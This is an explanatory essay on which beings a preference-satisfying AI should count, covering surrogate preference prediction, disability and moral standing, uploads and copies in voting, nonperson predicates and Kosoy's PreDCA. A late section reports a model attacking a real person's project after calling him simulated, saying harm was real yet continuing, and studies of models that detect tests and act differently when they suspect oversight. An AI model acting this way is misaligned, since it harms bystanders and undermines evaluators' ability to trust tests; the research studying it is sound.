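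Support can mean plain language, pictures, more time, or a trusted friend who understands someone's gestures. In terms of the Boltzmann rule, the aim is to raise β instead of guessing it. Once a man with a learning disability has visited both flats and slept a night in each, his choice between them is much better evidence of what he wants. An AI with unlimited patience and some skill at communication could provide much of this support. The shift described in that 2026 paper's title, *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, is sensible for AI as well as for hospitals.

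But support can't help someone in a coma choose. In such cases, the committee would have others act on their best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, which comes close to substituted judgement. Other cases are hard because someone's choice puts them in serious danger or a carer has too much influence over them. An AI that helps someone decide can also influence what they choose. For children, the convention itself keeps best interests as a primary consideration.

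### Can software predict what a patient would choose?

Substituted judgement is a prediction, so researchers can test its accuracy. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 studies in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates answered the same questions about imagined illnesses, mostly about whether the patient would want life-saving treatment. Surrogates matched the patient's answer about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than next of kin, and talking about the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help.

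Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a crude rule based on what Americans generally want, using no information about the individual. It predicted that a patient would want treatment if there was at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. On a subset of mostly easier questions, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time, and surrogates, including spouses, were right 78.4 per cent of the time.

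Relatives often overestimate how well they know a person's wishes. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, asked 667 Swiss people over 50 about their partners' wishes for the end of life. Respondents were right between 35 and 81 per cent of the time, depending on the question, yet more than 80 per cent believed they knew those wishes rather well or very well.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (September 2025) presented the first working predictor based on machine learning, which used survey data from 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. It was right up to 70.6 per cent of the time, and predicted better than the person's partner did. In Meier and colleagues' sample, which came from the same survey programme, 63.3 per cent wanted resuscitation. The two samples aren't identical, but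 a program that always answered "yes" would probably have been right about 63 per cent of the time, so the software made only about a fifth fewer errors than that program would have.

Language models can also learn from a patient's earlier choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic cancer patients generated from real patients' responses. Given 28 sample answers per patient, GPT-4 predicted new choices correctly about 70 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 64 per cent with ten answers and 53 per cent with five, barely better than chance. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), the same team tested it on 605 synthetic kidney patients, and it was 80 per cent accurate with five choices from each. GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models may well do better.

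The kidney patients, however, were simulated with a mixed-logit model, a statistical model that uses the same exponential formula as the Boltzmann rule. Their choices fit the rule by design, so the test can't show how GPT-4 would handle someone whose choices don't. The human tests are also limited, because researchers can only check a prediction against the answer of someone well enough to give one. These results are therefore relevant to an adult who has recently lost capacity, but provide almost no evidence about infants or people who have been severely impaired from birth. As Wilkinson and colleagues point out, a child who will never have capacity doesn't grow into an adult with capacity whom researchers could ask.

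Even an adult's stated preferences may be out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their wishes about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. Some of the software's "errors" may result from such changes, and no amount of past data would remove them.

### Objections to letting software predict

The most ambitious plan is a personalised preference predictor, a language model trained on one patient's emails, posts and medical records. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer its critics and defend it as an aid to surrogates.

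Some critics say that an accurate prediction can still fail to respect the patient. A speaker at the Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law (2025) conference argued that autonomy is valuable partly because it lets people live by their own values, not only because it gets them what they prefer. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox objected that respecting patients means understanding their reasons, which takes a shared history that software lacks. Earp and colleagues answer that this depends on what "understanding" means, and that patients don't always reach their preferences by reasoning anyway. They also point out that Starke and Jox later built the 2025 Swiss predictor. The objection has some force, but much of it applies to relatives too. A comatose patient isn't exercising autonomy when his daughter correctly guesses what he would want, and if she guesses wrong for loving reasons,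 he still gets a treatment he would have refused.

*Proposing a Better AI-Powered Solution to Predict Patients' Preferences* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that personalised predictors are unnecessary when a patient's messages reveal what they would want, since doctors can read the messages, and unhelpful when they don't, since the model will produce a plausible but unfounded answer. This seems right at both extremes, but many patients will fall in between, with small clues scattered over twenty years of correspondence that no one could read in a night. For these patients, software that finds the relevant passages and shows them to the family would be safer than software that predicts their choice.

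*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often leave out the wishes of marginalised patients, and that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. As with the pedestrian detectors that missed children, a good overall score could hide bad results for a small group. Developers can check for this by testing each group separately, if they have enough data on it.

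Most surrogates welcome the idea of a preference predictor as long as they stay in charge. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported it. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, argue that predictions could improve those decisions too. This makes sense if what a patient would want is part of what is good for them.

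In a hospital, the prediction of what a patient would want is advice to a relative, who can ignore it. A preference-satisfying AI would put that prediction into u(i) and act on it. If the prediction is right 70 per cent of the time, it is wrong about three patients in ten, and some of those mistakes are fatal. Where waiting is possible, the AI should keep the patient alive and comfortable and look for a way to ask the patient what they want.

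### Does standing depend on what a mind can do?

Everyone so far has had a c(i) of 1, however little they could understand. Some philosophers dispute that this is justified.

In *Practical Ethics*, Peter Singer uses "person" for a rational, self-aware being that sees itself as existing over time. Newborn babies aren't persons in this sense, and some animals may be. Singer argues that any mental ability demanding enough to exclude every animal will also exclude some humans. He says that including those humans merely because they are human is speciesism, which he compares to racism. Babies still count morally in his view, because equal pain matters equally whoever feels it. But he holds that killing a person is usually a greater wrong than killing a being with no wishes about its future.

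Jeff McMahan reaches a similar view in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). He argues that beings with sufficiently developed minds are owed equal respect, so no one may sacrifice one of them for a somewhat larger benefit to others. Beings below that threshold should be treated according to the strength of their interests, which depends partly on how closely a being's present mind is connected to its future mind. McMahan accepts that a human with the most profound mental impairments from birth has the same intrinsic moral standing as an animal with a similar mind, and he takes this partly as a reason to treat animals much better.

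Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, replied in *At the Margins of Moral Personhood* (2005). She thinks these comparisons are factually wrong, since Sesha loves music and returns affection in ways that a list of abilities leaves out. She also argues that being human is more like belonging to a family than belonging to a race. Parents don't check a child's abilities before deciding whether to care for it, and their care makes little sense unless other people also see the child as someone who matters. McMahan answers that a family tie gives the family special reasons to care for the child but doesn't show that strangers share those reasons, and that racists also appeal to kinship.

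McMahan's reply is awkward for Kittay's view when the stranger is a machine, because an AI belongs to no human family and kinship couldn't give it a reason of its own to protect Sesha. Kinship could give its designers a reason, and they could set c(i) to 1 for every living human because they care about those people. Kittay's factual point also supports that choice. An AI that weighted people by ability would have to measure ability, and it would be most likely to underrate those who are worst at showing it. Attempts to identify people by a mathematical threshold of agency run the same risk, and could exclude infants.

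Suppose the tenth person is a baby in the earlier plan, which gives nine people 1 unit each and takes 50 from the tenth. If the AI gives the baby a weight of 0.1 because of its limited mind, the plan scores +4 and goes ahead. If the 50 units were pain, Singer would count them in full and reject the plan, as Kittay would. They would disagree if the baby were instead to die painlessly in its sleep.

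## Do simulated people, uploads and copies count, and how many times?

Designers have a simple reason to count a baby or a comatose patient as human, which is that both have living human bodies, but a program can describe its childhood and beg not to be switched off without having a body. Suppose a preference-satisfying AI's world model contains three such programs. One is a chatbot playing a grieving widow for a drama class. Another is a research model of a bus driver, detailed down to the brain cells. The third is an upload, Ruth, a retired teacher who had her brain scanned before she died and now runs as software.

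Chatbots already play widows. Nobody has yet made a program like the other two.

### A character, a simulation and an upload

Counting the widow as a human would be a false positive. The AI would spend effort consoling someone who doesn't exist, and a single video game could add ten thousand more like her. Leaving her out harms no one if she isn't a real person.

A suffering character played by a program might be somebody real if the program has to create a suffering mind to play her. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think it is acceptable for a contented digital actor to play a bereaved character, unless the acting creates an inner character who really suffers. *Mental Models Of People Can Be People* goes further and argues that the characters in a human author's head can be people. For current language models, the evidence points towards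 mere acting. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, cite experiments in which models convincingly played historical figures while their internal representations of what is true stayed largely the same.

With the bus driver, a false negative is far more serious than a false positive. If the model is a person, the researchers may be putting someone through repeated simulated crashes and deleting them at the end of the day. An AI that mistakes a mere calculation for a person will block useful safety research to satisfy wishes that nobody has.

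If the AI fails to count Ruth, she loses her say in everything it decides, and anyone could delete her to free disk space. If it counts her when it shouldn't, because the upload isn't conscious or isn't Ruth, a program will keep a dead woman's influence for as long as it runs. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that a faithful emulation of a brain would be conscious, and that the person would survive in it much as people survive a coma. *Replication Ethics* (2017) is more doubtful, because a scan may not capture enough of the brain and nobody knows whether a replica would be conscious, or even work.

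### Why an accurate model might be a person

In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Yudkowsky expects an AI's models of people to become more like real people as they become more accurate, much as astronomers' models became more like the real solar system. Early astronomers predicted the planets' movements with circles upon circles that looked little like the actual solar system. Later models followed a simplified Uranus from moment to moment, and were accurate enough for astronomers to infer Neptune's existence from an unexplained disturbance in Uranus's orbit. Similarly, a very accurate model of a bus driver must predict everything the driver says, including remarks about having feelings, and the most precise way to do this may be to run something that works as the driver does. If asked whether it was conscious, such a model would say yes for much the same reason as the driver.

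An AI might test millions or even trillions of models and discard those that predict badly. If the models were people, each discarded model would die.

A preference-satisfying AI has particular reason to build such models because it needs to know what people want. The problem gets worse if the AI extrapolates preferences, because it might work out what the driver would want after learning more and thinking longer by running a version of the driver who learns and thinks.

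One reply is that an AI clever enough to simulate people would also be clever enough to avoid it. Yudkowsky answers that a human mind may not be the simplest mind that can be sentient, so a less advanced AI could create a sentient mind by accident while modelling its programmers. Another reply is that the models would contain abstractions instead of brain cells. Yudkowsky says that this would be convenient, but that nobody knows whether it is true. Language models have since become good at predicting human conversation without simulating brain cells. This suggests that useful prediction takes less detail than Yudkowsky feared, though something inside those models could still matter morally.

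### A test that may err in only one direction

Yudkowsky's remedy is a nonperson predicate, a test that the AI applies to a program before running it. His later *Nonperson predicate* (2015) gives the test two possible results, "Definitely not a person" and "Don't know". The AI may run a program only if the test returns the first. The test may return "Don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never return "Definitely not a person" for a person.

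Wrongly clearing a model that is a person is much worse than failing to clear one that isn't. If the test fails to clear a weather model, the AI has to forecast rain some other way. But if the test wrongly clears one in a million models that are people, and an AI tries out a trillion such models, it will create and delete a million people.

Yudkowsky asks for a test of what is *not* a person because it should be easier to build than a test of personhood, which would need a full account of consciousness. Designers could rule out a pocket calculator if they knew one thing that every conscious mind must have and the calculator lacks. Yudkowsky writes that a partial understanding of consciousness would be enough in theory, but he suspects that in practice nobody can clear up only half of the confusion.

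A nonperson predicate could answer "don't know" for programs it can't classify. A reader wondered whether such a test was impossible, since no program can always work out whether any given program will ever stop running. That result only rules out a test that always gives a definite answer and is always right. It is easy to write a checker that answers "definitely stops" for programs with no loops and "don't know" for all others.

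The test is hard to make useful. Yudkowsky points out that a test that cleared only rocks would be safe, but nobody could build an AI out of rocks. A useful test must clear some programs that predict human behaviour well, and these are the programs most likely to be people. The AI's search for accurate models would also tend to find any person the test had wrongly cleared, which is another example of Goodhart's law. Yudkowsky admitted in 2008 that he had no useful test.

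### Objections to the test

Nobody in the discussion of the post produced a usable test either. Someone suggested classifying anything that can't learn as not a person. That would exclude a table of tide times, but not a good model of a person, because people learn. It might also exclude a simulated person whose ability to form memories had been switched off but who could still feel pain.

Other readers suggested that the AI could save its models and resume them later instead of deleting them. This might prevent the deaths, but a simulated driver would still suffer in the simulated crash.

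A commenter on *Nonperson Predicates* objected that personhood may be a sliding scale, with a dog mattering less than a human and a fly less than a dog. The test could then clear any program below some low point on the scale. But if the AI ran a trillion programs that each mattered a millionth as much as a person, together they would matter as much as a million people.

A nonperson predicate would also make a poor person detector. An answer of "don't know" is a good reason not to run a program, but it doesn't justify giving the program a share in decisions. If the AI set c(i) to 1 for everything the test failed to clear, programs that aren't people, such as spreadsheets, could outvote people. A reply in the same discussion distinguishes the beings an AI must avoid creating from those whose wishes it should extrapolate. Designers could in theory specify the second group by pointing at people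 who exist now, since there are few borderline cases among them, but this would stop working once someone like Ruth existed.

### A thousand copies on the day of the vote

Ruth is an upload who lives in a village of 1,000 people, where an AI is deciding what to do with an empty field. Six hundred residents want a park, and the other 400, including Ruth, want a data centre. When the AI tallies everyone's preferences, Ruth is running as 1,000 identical copies. Unlike fake accounts, the copies have the preference they express, if uploads have preferences at all.

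Looking for the real Ruth won't help. *Replication Ethics* describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a machine scans and destroys someone's body, then sends the data to two places, where other machines rebuild the person. Both replicas have an equally good claim to be the original.

If **each copy gets one share**, the data centre wins by 1,399 to 600. This rule rewards anyone who can afford computers. Ruth needed only 202 copies to win, so if each extra copy cost £5 for the day, she could have bought the result for £1,005.

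**If the copies split one share,** the park wins by 600 to 400, and Ruth gains nothing by copying herself. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, countries would change their constitutions to stop elections going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". The change might be a similar rule that makes people share their voting power with their copies.

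How the copies split the share matters too. Suppose Ruth makes one copy, and that copy makes 998 more. If all 1,000 divide the share equally, the first copy and the copies it made get 99.9 per cent of it. If each creator gives up only part of their share, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest, the original Ruth can keep half. But any permanent split becomes unfair in time, because after twenty years the copies may have different friends, jobs and politics, and each would still have a tiny fraction of a vote.

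**Shares that grow as the copies diverge.** One simple version gives n copies a total of

1 + d(n − 1)

shares, where d runs from 0 for identical copies to 1 for copies as different as unrelated people. Ruth's thousand copies start with one share between them. At d = 0.1 they have about 101 shares, and at d = 0.21 they have about 211, enough to win the vote.

This rule rewards people who make copies early and make them look different. Ruth could give every copy a new accent and hobby and still ensure that they all wanted the data centre. The AI would need to measure how independently the copies form their views, which is harder than counting differences. The rule also penalises copies for staying alike, although ordinary residents don't lose their votes by agreeing with their neighbours.

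| Rule | Shares for 1,000 new copies | Shares once they are like strangers | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per copy | 1,000 | 1,000 | Buying computers |
| One split among copies | 1 | 1 | Not copying |
| Growing with divergence | 1 | 1,000 | Copying early and seeming different |

Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, come closest to the third rule. They treat identical copies as separate bearers of the same interests and think more is at stake as the copies diverge, but they offer no formula.

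### Votes, pain and death

The right count may depend on what the AI is deciding. Suppose a fault in the server puts all 1,000 copies in pain. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, which would make this a thousand times as bad as one copy in pain. If the copies split one share, the AI would treat this as no worse than one copy in pain.

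Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, observes that if one copy is deleted while others exist, someone can restore it from backup, so the deletion looks at worst like damage to property. He conjectures that nobody can back up a biological brain, which would make killing a human much worse. Once Ruth's copies have diverged, though, a backup of one can no longer restore another.

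Bostrom and Shulman count every run of a program when measuring experience, but they also say that societies able to mass-produce minds must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate how many minds people make. These positions are consistent because how much someone's suffering matters is a separate question from how much say they should have. For ordinary adults the same number answers both questions, and the formula U = Σᵢ c(i) · u(i) uses the single factor c(i) for both. Designers who expect uploads would do better to use a separate weight for each, for instance by protecting every copy fully from harm while giving new copies one vote to share.

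Even a perfect person detector wouldn't stop an AI from inflating the number of minds whose preferences it satisfies. Shulman and Bostrom describe digital minds with preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist. An AI that maximised the sum of satisfied preferences would have a reason to make huge numbers of these minds. An AI that mistook mannequins for contented people would have the same reason to make mannequins. A perfect detector would rule out the mannequins, but it might count the digital minds, because they might really have the preferences.

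*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes that paper for conflating a single mind that outweighs a human with a crowd of minds that outweighs humanity by its numbers. Hibbard's rule that every value must lie between 0 and 1 restrains a single mind with enormous desires but not a billion minds that like stars. Designers would also need some limit on creating minds. Shulman and Bostrom argue that such a limit needn't be unfair to software, because states would also limit human births if people could make a baby from garden waste every few minutes.

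### What counts as one program?

Ruth began as one woman, but a chatbot has no such starting point. Suppose a company uses 10,000 chips to run one language model in a million conversations at once. There could be one mind, 10,000 or a million, depending on whether a mind belongs to the model, the chip or the conversation.

Beckmann and Butlin assume only that the question is worth asking. They reject the chips as a candidate for the mind, because one conversation can move between computers in New York, Texas and California, and one chip can handle many conversations at once. They also consider the model as a whole a poor candidate, because it behaves so differently from one conversation to the next. They favour the model as it runs in a single conversation, or else one of two views based on personas, the stable characters a model can settle into. On the first of these views, a conversation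 contains two minds if the persona changes halfway through. On the second, all the stretches of conversation in which a model has the same persona belong to one mind.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argued that almost nothing except the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, so the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin tested this on a model that had drifted into claiming to be conscious. They edited the model's stored internal record of its own earlier replies but left the transcript unchanged. When asked who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times, and the edited one called itself a "language model" all ten times. This shows that something besides the transcript connected the steps and helped maintain the character, but it doesn't show that the model has a mind. The experiment was also small and preliminary,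 and it tested only one model.

*This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes six ways to draw the boundary, including one that follows a lineage of successive versions. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that individuals are hard to count when anyone can clone or fork them, and considers adding up computation instead. That avoids deciding where one mind ends, but still requires deciding how much computation amounts to a person.

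Lawyers have a more practical reason to count AIs. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve the internet connection. Months later, federal agents arrive because some AI in the chain used a defence contractor's network without permission. The paper distinguishes two tasks. "Thin" identification finds the human behind an AI's action, so that the law can hold that person responsible. "Thick" identification sorts the AIs into lasting agents with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the one that misbehaved.

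For today's software agents, a preference-satisfying AI mostly needs thin identification. If eighteen agents are all working for one householder, it should count the householder once and the agents not at all. This doesn't work for an upload like Ruth, because she doesn't represent another human. Thick identification might treat her thousand copies as one agent as long as they shared the same goals. But two neighbours with the same goals are still two people, so a rule that works well for directing penalties can still miscount people.

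### When a model takes real people for simulations

An AI can also make the reverse mistake and treat real people as simulated. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project whose maintainer was a real person who was not involved in the exercise. In its reasoning, the model described the maintainer as simulated.

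Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, re-created the situation safely and gave the model more and more evidence that the maintainer was real. When they asked it directly, the model increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking when they let it carry on with the task. Adding an explicit note not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Most of the other models they tested showed some gap between their answers and their actions.

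Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, which human programmers also use. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found, in any model, supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training which favours finishing tasks causes it, though their evidence for this is indirect.

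The pedestrian detectors missed people because of darkness, size or clothing. Here the model erred in the direction that let the plan go ahead, which is much closer to the worry about a powerful AI searching for high-scoring plans. The model's answers also differed from its actions, which shows why asking an AI who is human is a weak test of what it will do.

A general doubt about whether the world is real isn't necessarily dangerous. Suppose nine people gain 1 unit each from a plan and a tenth loses 50. If the AI thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the ten people are real, the plan scores 0.1 × (9 − 50) = −4.1, and the AI still refuses it. If it doubts only the tenth person, the plan scores +4, as before, and goes ahead. The danger comes from doubting the victims more than the beneficiaries, or from pursuing a reward, such as a finished task, that doesn't depend on anyone being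 real. Someone could also create such doubts by building simulated worlds to mislead an AI.

### How often models suspect a test, and what they do then

AI models now commonly suspect that their surroundings are simulated, but the rates vary widely with the model and the setting. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight recent models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. In more than half of their runs, most of the models considered whether the internet services they were using were simulated. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated. The figure was 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10 per cent for the others. The suspicions were all correct, since the researchers had simulated everything.

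*SayDo* (2026) tests models that control simulated robots. The models' visible reasoning suggested that they suspected they were being tested in 19 per cent of hazardous tasks with a single exchange, and in 6 per cent of hazardous tasks where the model kept acting and observing the results. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Models also suspect tests when told there isn't one. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told they were serving real users still indicated 15 to 55 per cent of the time that they were under evaluation. That was an experiment, however, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 voiced such suspicions much less often in real use than in alignment tests, which check for unwanted behaviour. But models may not write down everything they detect, since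 *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that every model it examined distinguished internally between tests and real use.

Suspicion seems to make a model behave better or worse depending on what it suspects. If a model thinks its victims are simulated, it has less reason to spare them, and in the re-created incident claims that the victims were simulated often accompanied attacks. A model has a reason to behave well if it thinks someone is checking its behaviour, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that this suspicion generally led models to hold back. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others, and two other models differed in the same direction. But in one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the right answer to the test, and then carried out the hazardous instruction.

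Some evidence suggests otherwise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test. The robot figures are also only correlations, and the tasks that look most like tests may be the ones with the most obvious dangers.

This makes apparent progress hard to interpret. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack in 60 per cent of the simulated scenarios, compared with 1 per cent or fewer for Anthropic's later models. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, and the later models raised it far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement would remain if the models thought nobody was checking. Because the victim in the July incident was real, they advise testers to take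 harmful conduct seriously even when a model says its victims are simulated.

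## Can people be picked out by a mathematical definition of agency?

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher who works on mathematical theories of intelligent agents, has proposed a way for an AI to find the people it should serve without starting from a description of a human. In her proposal, called PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), the AI searches its model of the universe for agents that could have prevented its creation, decides which of them are human, and pursues a combination of those humans' goals.

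Kosoy thinks "agent" and "values" have a simple core that a designer could specify correctly on the first try. Much of PreDCA is defined mathematically, at least in outline, but the step that separates humans from other agents is not.

### Which programs is the universe running?

PreDCA builds on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory by Kosoy and Alexander Appel. Most formal models of AI describe the world from the AI's own viewpoint, in terms of what its sensors will show after each possible action. In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy gives the example of someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera. From the AI's viewpoint, "every pixel is black" is a very simple event, so it might take seriously the theory that the laws of physics change whenever that happens. An AI of this kind also can't represent anything that happened before it existed,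 so it couldn't look for its makers.

Kosoy's AI describes the universe from outside, then looks for itself by working out where its own source code is running and on what inputs. This requires a definition of "running". In Kosoy's theory, the universe runs a program exactly when the physical world would be different if the program's output were different. *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (Soto, 2022) gives the example of a robot that moves left if a program outputs 0 and right if it outputs 1.

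In an intermediate case, a lamp might be red 80 per cent of the time if the output were 0 and 20 per cent of the time if it were 1, and green otherwise. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for red and 0.2 for green, or 0.4 in total, so the probability that the program is running is at least 0.6.

The test for whether the universe runs a computation works only if the AI is unsure of the output. If the AI already knows the output, as with 2 + 2, the universe trivially counts as running the computation. The theory is called "infra-Bayesian" because the AI handles this kind of uncertainty with a set of probability distributions and judges each plan by the one that gives it the worst expected result.

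Unusually, the theory doesn't count a mind more times when it is copied. Kosoy told Filan that a program either exists in the universe or doesn't, and that the number of copies receiving the same input isn't well defined. It is hard to say whether one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors counts as two copies, as two servers in separate rooms seem to, or whether thicker wires would add to the number. On this view, Ruth, the uploaded teacher, gains nothing by running a thousand identical copies of herself on the day of the vote.

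Once the copies have different experiences, the theory can distinguish them as runs of one program on different inputs. That doesn't mean they should have separate votes. If twenty years of memories are only input, a thousand Ruths with different friends and politics might still count as one program with one goal.

### What is a program trying to do?

This theory treats a person as a program that takes everything they have seen and done and produces their next action. To find a program's goal, the AI considers every possible goal and checks how well the program serves it. The obvious problem is that any program perfectly serves the goal "do exactly what this program does".

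Kosoy's remedy is to penalise complicated goals. Soto illustrates this with Alice, who takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a large basket. The goal "pick an apple, then a pomegranate, then a strawberry, then a tomato" fits her choices completely, but "pick red things" is much shorter and more natural.

The score g measures how well a program pursues a given goal. It depends on the share of policies, or complete rules for acting, that would serve the goal at least as well:

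g = −log₂(share of policies that do at least as well)

Each extra point of g halves the number of policies that could match the program. The AI can compare goals by subtracting from g the number of bits needed to write each goal down. Suppose Alice's basket holds 30 different items, eight of them red, and the rival policies draw four at random.

| Goal | Random draws that do as well | g | Bits to describe | Net score |
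|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick red things | 1 in 391 | 8.6 | 3 | 5.6 |
| Pick these four, in this order | 1 in 657,720 | 19.3 | 19.3 | 0 |

The 3 bits identify one colour out of eight. The exact list has the higher g, but the bits needed to describe it cancel the gain.

The full theory avoids giving mannequins a high g by making simple policies come up more often than complicated ones in the comparison. A mannequin that has stood still through a thousand checks looks extremely purposeful compared with policies that move at random. But "do nothing" is one of the simplest policies, so the comparison easily produces a match for the mannequin, and its g is low. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) develops the idea into a general measure of agency, which searches over possible goals and starting beliefs together. A program's score on this measure can't be much higher than the number of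 bits needed to describe its behaviour.

A sleeping man does better under this definition than under a test based only on observed behavior, because his score also reflects the part of his program that covers what he would do if someone woke him. The AI would still have to learn that program from evidence, which may be scarce if the man is a stranger.

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants, since many combinations of goals and mistakes fit it equally well. Kosoy disagrees because the penalty rules out the most contrived goals, but she hasn't proved that only one goal remains. She conjectured that the behaviour of a perfectly rational agent with known starting beliefs would determine its goal almost completely. She later noted that the conjecture was false as stated, though other versions might hold.

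She suspects that the goal becomes somewhat ambiguous for anyone less than perfectly rational, and that the AI could resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily or cautiously. The AI shouldn't decide arbitrarily whether the baby at the top of the stairs wants the cat or wants to fall.

### Who could have stopped the AI from existing?

Call the AI G and some other agent H. H is a precursor of G if H could have followed a policy under which G would never have existed, meaning that G's source code would not have run.

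The person who switched the AI on is a precursor. Soto points out that the person's cat and distant aliens are precursors too, because the cat could have gnawed through the power cable and the aliens could have invaded long ago. A precursor need not have wanted to prevent the AI or known that it was coming.

The definition can fail to pick out even the programmer who switched the AI on, which looks like the easiest case. Suppose that, under one hypothesis about the universe, she was certain to switch it on. To work out what would have happened if she hadn't, the AI considers only the possibilities within that hypothesis in which she didn't, and there are none. Kosoy suggests also examining vaguer versions of the hypothesis, hoping that some leave her choice open.

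Here is how the definition seems to handle six candidates. The verdicts are inferences from Kosoy's wording and not her own answers.

| Candidate | Agent? | Precursor? |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer | Yes | Yes, she could have deleted the code |
| Her cat | Probably | Yes, it could have bitten the cable |
| The company that employs her | Perhaps | Yes, it could have cancelled the project |
| A villager on another continent | Yes | Almost certainly |
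| Her six-month-old son | Unclear | Yes, he could have kept her at home |
| A girl born the year after | Yes, in time | No |

The villager qualifies because the definition allows any policy, however unlikely. He could have learned to program twenty years earlier, joined the company and sabotaged the project. Dead people qualify by the same reasoning. Kosoy says that the unrestricted definition covers any human who ever lived, and maybe some earlier hominids. More than 100 billion humans have been born, so if each had equal weight, the people alive today would have less than a tenth of the total.

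A mathematical definition of agency might not count each person exactly once. If a company is an agent in its own right, the definition might count its staff both as themselves and as part of the firm. It can also count one person as several agents, since some psychologists describe people that way. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* recommends treating each human as one agent until that simpler model clearly fails. It adds that several agents inside one person might cooperate so well that they behave as one.

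**The infant** is a precursor because of his mother's job. A baby born on another continent an hour before the AI started could hardly have stopped it, however he cried, while one born there five years earlier could at least have influenced people who influenced others. It's hard to see why that difference should decide whose wishes count. Whether the boy is an agent depends on what his program includes. At six months he pursues few goals well. But if the program includes how his brain will learn and grow, it behaves like an adult when given twenty years of input.

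A girl born after the AI is built can never be a precursor, because nothing she does could have prevented the AI. Her wishes would count only through precursors who cared about her. The same rule stops the AI from raising its score by creating contented people, or speakers that report satisfaction, because no agent whose existence depends on the AI's choices can be a precursor.

The list could also include a human upload made before the AI was. In a discussion with Soto, Kosoy said that if one program is an uploaded human, any program she knows to be functionally equivalent is an uploaded human too.

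### Telling humans from the other precursors

Once the AI has found the precursors, Kosoy wants it to sort them into three classes with a rough classifier. Humans are "benign". Other agents in the AI's ordinary past, such as cats and earlier AIs, are "irrelevant". Agents that are definitely not humans, animals or earlier AIs, such as beings who might be simulating the AI's whole world, are "malign". If any precursor in a hypothesis is malign, the AI discards the hypothesis.

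Kosoy lists some possible ingredients for a classifier that picks out people: g, how much computing an agent can do, what designers know about other AIs, and a very rough model of humans based on neuroscience. She says she has no concrete plan for making the classifier good enough, because that needs knowledge from outside computer science.

The original difficulty therefore remains, because PreDCA's mathematics reduces the universe to a list of agents that could have prevented the AI from existing but doesn't identify which of them are people. If PreDCA wrongly classes a woman as irrelevant, the AI will leave her goals out.

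Classing her as malign could be worse, because the AI would then reject the true hypothesis about the universe. If each of eight billion living precursors had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being misclassified this way, the AI would make the mistake about eight times on average, and almost certainly at least once. The word "definitely" is meant to prevent this. Like Yudkowsky's nonperson predicate, the test has to be much more reliable in one direction than the other: it must almost never class a harmless person as malign, even if it misses some malign agents.

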